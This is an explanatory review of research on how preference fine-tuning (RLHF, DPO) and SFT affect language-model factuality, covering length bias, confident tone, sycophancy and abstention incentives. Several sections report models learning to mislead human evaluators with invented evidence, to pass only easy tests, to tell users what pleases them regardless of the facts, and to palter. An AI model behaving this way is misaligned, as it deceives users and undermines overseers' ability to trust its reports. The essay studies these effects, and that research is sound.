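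Biographies are an unusually hard test because many of the subjects are obscure. In the paper's examples, all the models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a well-known actor. For the much less famous Marianne McAndrew, the SFT model's answer was fairly short, while the model with DPO wrote a detailed one with many errors. DPO made answers 22% longer on biographies and 64% longer on AlpacaEval as a whole.

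Llama-2-Chat had the lowest biography score in the comparison, with 43.6 errors per response. It was also the most helpful on AlpacaEval, where a judge model rated its answers above those of the SFT-and-DPO model 66% of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment on proprietary commercial data can also encourage false statements. The result is suggestive, but it can't be attributed to RLHF, because Meta's SFT and preference data both differed from theirs and there is no score for Llama-2-Chat after its SFT stage alone.

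### Training on more factual text

Before these experiments, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller pilot with Llama-2 7B, in which every stage of training aimed only at accurate biographies. To get training text more accurate than the model's own, they gave the pretrained model retrieved documents to use while writing biographies of 500 people. With the documents, its FActScore on the test biographies rose from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model to write without the documents.

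SFT on the more accurate text produced a less accurate model (a score of 35.7) than SFT on text that the same model had written from memory (37.9). However, a gap of about two points between single runs is weak evidence on its own.

DPO gave a far clearer result. In one run, the preferred answers came from the model with access to documents and the rejected answers from the model without it. The score dropped to 23.5, and errors rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. In another run, the model wrote all the answers without documents, and FActScore determined which ones were preferred. The score rose to 41.6, slightly above the pretrained model's.

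Lin and colleagues conclude that the retrieved text contained facts the model didn't know, and that learning to produce such text taught it to state unfamiliar things. Length is an unlikely alternative explanation, because the biographies written with documents contained slightly fewer facts than those written without. But the two kinds of text could have differed in other ways, such as how specific they were. A model can learn to prefer specific dates and titles without learning the right ones, and the experiment didn't separate this effect from that of unknown facts.

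The pilot shows that making the example answers more accurate is not enough to make a model factual, and can make it less factual if the examples state things the model has no way of knowing.

### A factuality-aware version

The remedy in *FLAME* applies this finding to general training. The SFT model first separates instructions that call for a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The non-factual instructions keep their human answers in the SFT data. For each factual instruction, the pretrained model writes ten replacement answers, guided by five similar instructions with their human responses. The new model therefore learns the form of a good answer from people but takes its facts from pretraining.

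For the DPO stage, the researchers kept the ordinary preference pairs and added a second set for factuality. They scored each answer to a factual instruction by the share of its atomic facts that retrieved documents supported, and preferred the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. They discarded a pair if the two answers' instruction-following scores differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale, to avoid rewarding an answer that is accurate because it ignores the question.

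Compared with ordinary SFT and DPO, the full method raised FActScore by 5.6 points on biographies, 7.1 on the AlpacaEval questions and 6.0 on FAVA. Errors per biography fell from 35.0 to 28.5, while the number of correct facts rose slightly. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval, a judge preferred its answers 51% of the time, so there was no measured loss of helpfulness.

The changed SFT data produced most of the improvement on biographies, raising the score from 42.3 with the standard method to 46.3 when followed by ordinary DPO. On the AlpacaEval questions, the factual preference pairs contributed more. Without the sorting step, SFT on a mixture of both kinds of answer gave worse results for factuality and for following instructions.

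The gain may be smaller than it appears, because the method selects training answers by almost the same quantity that FActScore measures and so may partly teach the model to score well on that kind of checker. The improved model also still scored 5.2 points below the pretrained model with its five examples, though it gave about ten more correct facts per biography.

### Studies that found gains

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT, the first well-known RLHF model, gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. The gain was equally large on the questions that had not been selected by testing them on GPT-3. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

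*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the model, gave TruthfulQA scores for each stage, averaged over model sizes. The score was 22% for GPT-3, 21% after SFT and 41% after PPO, so the whole gain came at the preference stage.

A second test, on closed-domain tasks such as summarising a document, gave the opposite pattern. Answers to these tasks should contain only information from the supplied text. GPT-3 added other information in 41% of cases, compared with 8% after SFT and 17% after PPO. The final model was still much better than GPT-3, but PPO had undone some of the improvement from SFT. These errors also differ from those in a biography, because a model can avoid them by using only the supplied text and needs no other knowledge of the subject.

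OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared one model before and after post-training, which included RLHF. On TruthfulQA, the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the tuned version was much better. OpenAI had collected ChatGPT answers that users flagged as false and obtained further comparisons for the reward model, so part of the preference signal was about factual errors.

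GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed, from 73.7% before post-training to 74.0% after it, but its confidence became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. OpenAI measured calibration on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 in the tuned one.

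In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of preference training by starting every run from an existing SFT model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it with DPO on many preference datasets and compared DPO with PPO on some of them. The best data raised scores for truthfulness and instruction following by up to eight points. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Factuality scores barely changed, but the researchers measured factuality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model can choose the same answers on an exam and still add false details when it writes freely.

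PPO can also reduce false claims in free text when the preference data is about false claims. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two existing SFT versions of Llama. For each training question, the model wrote an answer, and GPT-4 listed the false statements in it. GPT-4 then rewrote the answer until it found no more errors, up to a limit of five rewrites. The reward model learned to prefer the corrected answer to the original, and PPO trained the model using those rewards.

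The test used about 1,000 held-out questions in five domains. GPT-4 split each response into factual statements and judged each one true, false or unknown. Only the false statements counted as hallucinations. The table shows the average share of false statements per response.

| | Alpaca before | Alpaca after PPO | Vicuna before | Vicuna after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 30.9% | 28.3% | 27.8% | 25.9% |
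| Finance | 29.0% | 28.7% | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| Science | 13.2% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.5% |
| Education | 28.9% | 26.3% | 27.6% | 25.4% |
| Open domain | 29.0% | 25.0% | 30.3% | 25.8% |

The rate fell in nine of the ten comparisons, by about two points on average. The share of responses with at least one false statement fell more, by about ten points in the open domain for both models. But *The Dawn After the Dark* describes the new responses as more concise, and a response with fewer statements has fewer chances to contain a false one. The paper doesn't give the number of statements per response, so shorter responses could explain part of the improvement.

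In this experiment, GPT-4 both wrote the preferred answers and graded the results. It judged claims from its own knowledge, without a search. Its judgments matched human annotators' on 92% to 95% of statements, but the annotators had checked answers from ChatGPT. Agreement might be lower for a model that had learned to write what GPT-4 accepts. The training and test questions also came from the same collection. The result is best read as a modest gain under favourable conditions.

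### Why the results differ

Lin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the effect of preference fine-tuning on factuality depends on what the preferences reward, because they changed the preference data and kept the SFT model and the algorithm the same. The SFT model scored 44.7 on biographies. DPO lowered the score to 42.3 with pairs chosen for following instructions and raised it to 47.1 with pairs chosen for factual accuracy. The model trained on the accuracy pairs made fewer errors than the SFT model, but a judge preferred its answers to those of the model trained on the instruction-following pairs only 41% of the time.

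This fits most of the other results. The HH data used for the Pythia models had no explicit focus on truth, and their scores fell. GPT-4's reward model was trained on answers flagged as false, and *The Dawn After the Dark* used almost nothing but corrections. InstructGPT fits less well. Its contractors put helpfulness first when they compared training answers, yet its TruthfulQA score doubled at the preference stage. Truthfulness was still one of their criteria, though, and raters can recognise the kind of misconceptions found in TruthfulQA more easily than an invented date in the life of a minor actor.

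That difference in the questions probably explains more than the choice between PPO and DPO. Within a single training run, a model could gain on TruthfulQA by becoming more cautious and lose on biographies by adding detail about people it has little information about. Exams such as MMLU test neither caution nor added detail, and the two comparisons that used exam questions found almost no change. Lin and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, but scored the answers by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answers. After ordinary DPO, one overlap measure fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and another rose from 0.20 to 0.54. They attribute this conflict, which leaves the result unclear, to the longer answers.

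The loss also occurs at different stages. SFT caused most of it for Pythia and for the Llama-2 biographies, but in the closed-domain tests of InstructGPT, SFT produced a large gain and PPO reversed part of it. For SFT, Pythia was trained on chosen responses from HH, Llama-2 on human answers from Open Assistant, and InstructGPT on demonstrations by OpenAI's trained contractors. Because SFT can itself change factuality, comparing an assistant with its pretrained model does not isolate the effect of PPO.

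Increasing model size helps somewhat among small models. The smallest InstructGPT model did not improve when larger ones did, and the smallest Pythia models apparently couldn't do the test at all. But a 70-billion-parameter model still became less factual when writing biographies, so size alone doesn't prevent such losses. Any trend with size remains uncertain because no study here trained a wide range of model sizes on identical data with comparable settings and then checked the factuality of their free text.

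Fine-tuning on ordinary preference data probably makes answers longer, with more true facts and more false ones, and lowers precision on obscure subjects. There is better evidence that the preference stage itself increases the number of false claims than that it lowers the percentage of true ones. The evidence for a lower percentage is mainly a 2.4-point drop after DPO on 183 biographies and a larger drop that Sun and colleagues measured after PPO on the AlpacaFarm data.

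### What developers report in 2026

Current models are far more capable than any of these, and their developers publish factuality results in the system cards that accompany a release. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, issued in September 2026, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. The same pattern appeared in the Llama-2 biographies, where more attempts produced more of both. For Claude Sonnet 5, also released in 2026, Anthropic reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6.

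Successive models can differ a lot on such tests. In 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compared the GPT-5 models with earlier ones on real user requests. The main GPT-5 model made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9, compared with 6.8). GPT-5's reasoning version had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 12.7% for the earlier reasoning model o3. All four models could browse the web, so these rates depend on how well they search and read, as well as on what they remember.

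None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of RLHF, because each compares two finished models that may differ in pretraining data, size, SFT, preference data and search tools, and both may have had reinforcement learning for reasoning. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier release, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes Astra's better alignment to changes that range from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Even if the newer of two such models made far fewer false claims, its preference stage could still have made it less factual, if better pretraining more than made up for the loss. To measure the effect of the preference stage, a developer would have to release scores for one model before and after it, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

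## Why would training on human approval produce more false statements?

Training on approval can teach a model to make false claims if raters like what those claims add and don't notice that they are false. Suppose that a detail makes an answer g reward points more appealing and has a probability p of being true. If it is false, raters notice with probability d and take off c points. Including the detail then raises the expected reward when

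g > (1 − p) × d × c.

Assume a birthplace has a 30% chance of being right and c = 1. If raters catch one error in five, the expected penalty for including it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 points, so including it raises the expected score if raters value the detail at 0.15. If they caught every error, the penalty would be 0.7. Real raters judge whole answers and don't add up points, but the formula separates how much they like detail (g), how often they spot errors (d) and how much they mind them (c).

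Even a slight bias can matter, because training amplifies it. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, the odds of one answer over another change by a factor of e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Suppose raters choose a false answer over a true one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1. With β = 0.02, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. A model's rate of giving the false answer would then rise from 10% to 94%. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop well short of it.

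### Longer answers

Raters often prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's gain in reward came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). They grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band.

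| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The last row shows what happened when Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. OpenAI models simulating human raters scored the results about as highly as those of ordinary PPO.

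Those raters may also have a length bias, but length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. More descriptive answers usually contain more claims.

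On WebGPT, the reward model had learned little apart from a preference for longer answers. It predicted human choices 61.5% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. After the researchers balanced the lengths in its training data, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

Singhal and colleagues did not check facts, so the link between length and false statements depends on other evidence, such as the decline in precision over the course of a biography and the mostly false claims that DPO added to biographies in *FLAME*. Singhal and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 in all these PPO runs, and answers on WebGPT still more than doubled in length, so LoRA does not prevent this kind of change.

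Longer answers do not always score higher. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave longer answers markedly lower scores in tests on mathematical reasoning.

### A confident tone

Raters also treat style as evidence of accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group mark ten types of error in them. In a regression of the quality scores on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect, which means c in the formula was low.

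In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked a sample of the texts themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

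This is good evidence that a confident tone lowers d, the chance that a rater catches an error. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Quality and assertiveness scores correlated at 0.68, but good answers may sound more assured anyway. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality, but the two models differ in many other ways. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary.

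If training rewards confidence, a model could become less factual without writing more. "He may have been born in Leeds" and "He was born in Leeds" are about equally long, but only the second is plainly false if he was born in York.

### Raters who cannot check

A rater with a few minutes and no reference material has to judge an answer by how plausible it sounds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether PPO exploits this. In their reading task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one fitted to judgements of such arguments and the other to general chat preferences. In a programming task, a different model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each program. They chose this reward because evaluators in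 a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after PPO on 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program. The researchers screened the evaluators beforehand and paid them more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
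|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong human judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved. The reading model invented evidence both before and after PPO, but its inventions were more convincing afterward. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of statistics the model had made up. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers directly, correctness rose and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less.

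The main objection concerns the training setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The code gave the reward model no passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

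They then switched to Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. With the general reward, PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they again shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the task-specific reward. They found less severe truncation in the programming task and doubted that it explained most of the effect.

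In a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long articles either.

The critique is strong enough that the reading results provide little evidence about RLHF in general. They are still relevant to questions about obscure people, where the policy often lacks the facts and the rater can't easily look them up. The reward then depends almost entirely on how convincing the answer sounds.

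### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is when a model adopts a user's view at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, and a regression used those comparisons to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that a response would be preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

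Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the correction gave no explanation. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

Some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, but using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced two of the three forms measured. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

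*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further. It re-examined HH and two other preference datasets and found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

A small average effect can still lead to a large change after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the starting model can produce. An average over a whole dataset can hide this overrepresentation. In the paper's experiments, a measured bias in the reward towards agreement predicted which way the model's behaviour would shift.

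Sycophancy can cause large errors. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven model families in which models agreed with users' stated wrong beliefs 64% of the time on average. But sycophancy requires a user to express a view, and a request for a biography usually doesn't, so sycophancy probably doesn't explain the errors that FActScore finds.

### Claims that ignore the evidence

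A model may also learn to make whichever claim pleases people, even when it has the correct information. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for statements made without regard to their truth. They tested a simulated shopping assistant before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price. The assistant had information that the product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way.

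The table shows how often a model based on Llama-3-8B told the user that the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The share of answers that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44% on average across the three cases, which were equally common. Length can't explain this drop, because the test covers a single claim.

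Liang and colleagues also asked the model about the feature in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave each option. They define a Bullshit Index as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between those probabilities and the model's explicit claims. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the probabilities, and an index near 1 means they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model could still tell what was true but had become less committed to reporting it. The measure is indirect because a multiple-choice probability may not reflect what determines the model's wording in a conversation.

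The shopping test also made deception unusually rewarding, because the person the model had to satisfy couldn't see the feature. In a more varied set of 2,400 scenarios, RLHF raised the frequency of four kinds of misleading language by only 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shopping test. Human annotators barely agreed on what counted as misleading.

One of the four kinds is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In the shopping test, the estimated harm that paltering did to users' decisions nearly doubled after RLHF. FActScore would count paltering statements as correct because they are true.

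### No credit for "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the problem to how developers grade models. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it says "I don't know" to the other 60, it scores 40 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it averages a score of 46 and 54 errors. Right-or-wrong grading therefore ranks the guessing model higher.

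The paper proposes a penalty for wrong answers, like the one suggested for SimpleQA. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.5, each error loses one point, and the guessing model's score drops to 46 − 54 = −8. At t = 0.75, each error loses three points, and its score drops to −116. The cautious model scores 40 in both cases.

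Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details.

This argument better explains why false answers persist than why RLHF would increase them. Pretraining already produces false answers. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the paper predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. According to the paper, RLHF and DPO have also reduced some common misconceptions. Benchmarks influence which methods and models developers choose, but they don't set the reward in ordinary RLHF. Raters could still create the same incentive. In the ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected, refusals lowered scores far more than factual errors did, although refusing a reasonable request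 is not always the same as admitting ignorance.

### Separating the causes

If raters prefer longer answers, the model should make more claims and therefore more errors, even if it is no less accurate about anything it would have said before. Penalizing abstention has a similar effect because the model attempts more questions and fills in more details. Answers can also get worse without getting longer if raters favor confidence or agreement with the user, check facts poorly, or disregard evidence.

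The biographies in *FLAME* fit the first pattern, since DPO increased the number of both correct facts and errors. The second pattern could also be present, because averages don't show whether the claims common to both versions became less accurate. One could test this by comparing equal numbers of claims on the same topics before and after training.

Removing one bias does not isolate its effect, because the model may switch to another way of raising its reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length is most likely to shift the pressure to sycophancy and expressed confidence. Length could therefore have caused the original loss of precision even if precision did not recover after the correction. The same paper cites experiments in which GRPO lengthened answers without a reward model trained on preferences. The reward came from a written rubric, with 90% of the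 weight on criteria for including something, so training can lengthen answers without human raters.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tested the preference labels more directly. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of seven models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B, and lowered it in the two that had started with the highest rates. The researchers then swapped the labels on pairs in which the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true, and gave extra weight to differences in factuality. With these changes, all seven models hallucinated less than they did with standard DPO.

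The result supports the view that some of the damage comes from labels that favour false answers. But GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may have partly learned its standards. The hallucination rate was the share of whole responses with a low factuality score, so it can't separate extra errors in longer answers from lower accuracy at the same length.

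### Would better raters solve the problem?

If the cause is raters' poor judgement, improving it should help. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, paid annotators or carefully combining several people's ratings. Others propose giving raters AI assistants that look for errors. To estimate how much an ideal judge could achieve, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. When Claude 2's reward model picked, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the judge always preferred the truth.

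Effort alone doesn't make raters reliable. In the study by Wen and colleagues, programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after PPO and still made more mistakes judging them. In Sharma and colleagues' test, crowdworkers without internet access became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. An AI assistant that checks a model's answers from memory could miss the same obscure facts as the model, so both raters and assistants need evidence they can consult.

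Even if raters caught every error (d = 1), a model could still gain on average by including details that might be false. With c = 1, a detail with a 60% chance of being true would incur an average penalty of 0.4 points, which is less than its benefit if raters valued it at 0.5. To change that, developers would have to tell raters to penalise errors more heavily or build a reward that directly favours true answers.

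## Does fine-tuning erase facts or change how the model uses them?

Fine-tuning can erase facts or change how the model uses them, and a count of errors doesn't show which has happened. Suppose a pretrained model correctly gives an actor's birthplace as York, but gives Leeds after fine-tuning. Training may have erased the fact, so that nothing in the weights still favours York. Or the weights may still hold the fact but the question no longer brings it out, which is a failure of recall. Guessing is a third kind of error, in which the pretrained model had no information about the birthplace and left it out, but the tuned model makes one up.

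The remedy depends on why the model makes factual errors. If fine-tuning erases facts, protecting the weights could prevent the loss. If the model is guessing, the reward needs to favour leaving out a claim over guessing. If the model still stores the fact but fails to recall it, a different prompt or some reasoning before the answer may be enough. For preference fine-tuning, the evidence points more towards failed recall and guessing than towards erasure, though most of it is indirect.

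### Training on facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a pretrained model from Google, on short factual questions such as where a place is located. They first measured how well the model already knew each answer. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded 16 randomly sampled answers and one produced by always choosing the most probable next token. They then sorted the questions into four categories based on the 170 answers to each.

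They then trained the model on 6,142 questions from a single category. The table shows its accuracy on separate test questions that the pretrained model had always answered correctly. The "peak" is when accuracy on a development set was highest, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data.

| Training questions | Pretrained model's answers | Share of all questions | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 passes |
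|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always right | 24% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but some samples right | 17% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The training answers were correct, so false data can't explain the drop to 55.8%. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and most of the damage came after the peak, as it memorised them. In datasets that mixed known and unknown questions, accuracy across the whole test set roughly followed a linear formula:

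accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model had learned, as fractions of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds that were present. For example, learning where places are located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without drawing on its knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) instead attribute much of the forgetting to interference between new facts and similar stored ones.

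Gekhman and colleagues counted both erased facts and failed recall as hallucinations, so their experiment can't separate the two. But the model's errors on highly known questions can't just have been guesses about facts it never learned, since it had answered those questions correctly before fine-tuning.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained without the replacement answered every test question and got 43% right at peak accuracy. With the replacement, it answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

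These results are more relevant to SFT than to PPO, because PPO trains on the policy's own answers rather than on text from other writers. They fit the pilot in *FLAME*, where training a model on text that drew on retrieved documents made it less factual.

### Learning a default answer

PPO can still teach a model what to do when it lacks a fact. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) observe that training can't easily connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, but the model can reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions usually get. They call this a "blind guess", the one distribution of answers that would minimise the total loss if the model had to use it for every unfamiliar training example.

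Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with MMLU exam questions. In one training set, the correct options for familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, but those for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the tuned model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whichever option was right. In a similar trivia experiment, they changed the answers to unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", and the model learned to abstain mainly on unfamiliar test questions. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, abstention no longer depended on familiarity.

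With PPO, the reward determines whether the model guesses or abstains by default on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took off 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for it. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters mark down refusals more than errors, which could push a model towards guessing in the same way.

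If the unfamiliar claims in a reward model's training data mostly have high scores, the model will tend to give high scores to any claim it can't assess, and PPO will encourage more such claims. Kang and colleagues therefore built a "conservative" reward model that gives unfamiliar claims low scores. They used Llama 2 7B to write the training responses and FActScore to label the facts, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. They then trained the reward model from the same pretrained Llama, so topics unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the model that wrote the responses. Responses on those topics contained many errors and had low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on responses from GPT-3.5, which could include true facts that Llama hadn't learned.

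| Share of facts that were true | SFT only | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two PPO models gave about the same number of true facts, so the improvement came from fewer false claims. For *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and its owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model with the conservative reward described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

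Part of the conservative reward model's advantage may come from being better at judging the base model's style, since it learned from text written by the same base model that PPO was training. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Even so, the results show that PPO can make a model's text more factual without giving it any new facts.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

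Researchers can also look for stored facts inside the network. Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the same models after SFT alone and after the developers' full fine-tuning. They gave each model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and had it label them true or false. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced one hidden state (the vector for one position at one layer) with the corresponding one from the true statement. If the answer moved towards "true", that location carried information about the fact.

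The resulting maps were nearly identical before and after fine-tuning. For Llama, the correlation between the pretrained and fully tuned models was between 0.98 and 1.00 on all seven sets of statements, including one with facts from the fine-tuning data. Hidden states from the pretrained model almost always worked when Du and colleagues copied them into the tuned model. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that fine-tuning added new ways of representing facts while keeping the old ones usable.

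Du and colleagues also subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives a direction along which the model separates truth from falsehood. A classifier using the pretrained Llama's direction labelled the tuned models' hidden states about as accurately as one using their own directions; accuracy differed by less than four percentage points.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't erase facts wholesale, but it doesn't show that every fact survived. The statements were simple, many of them about cities, translations or which of two numbers is larger. The maps also averaged over many statements, so a model could lose an obscure actor's birthplace without any visible change in the maps. The models only had to judge whether a statement was true, not recall a fact. And a model that separates true from false internally can still write falsehoods,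 as Liang and colleagues suspected of their shopping assistant.

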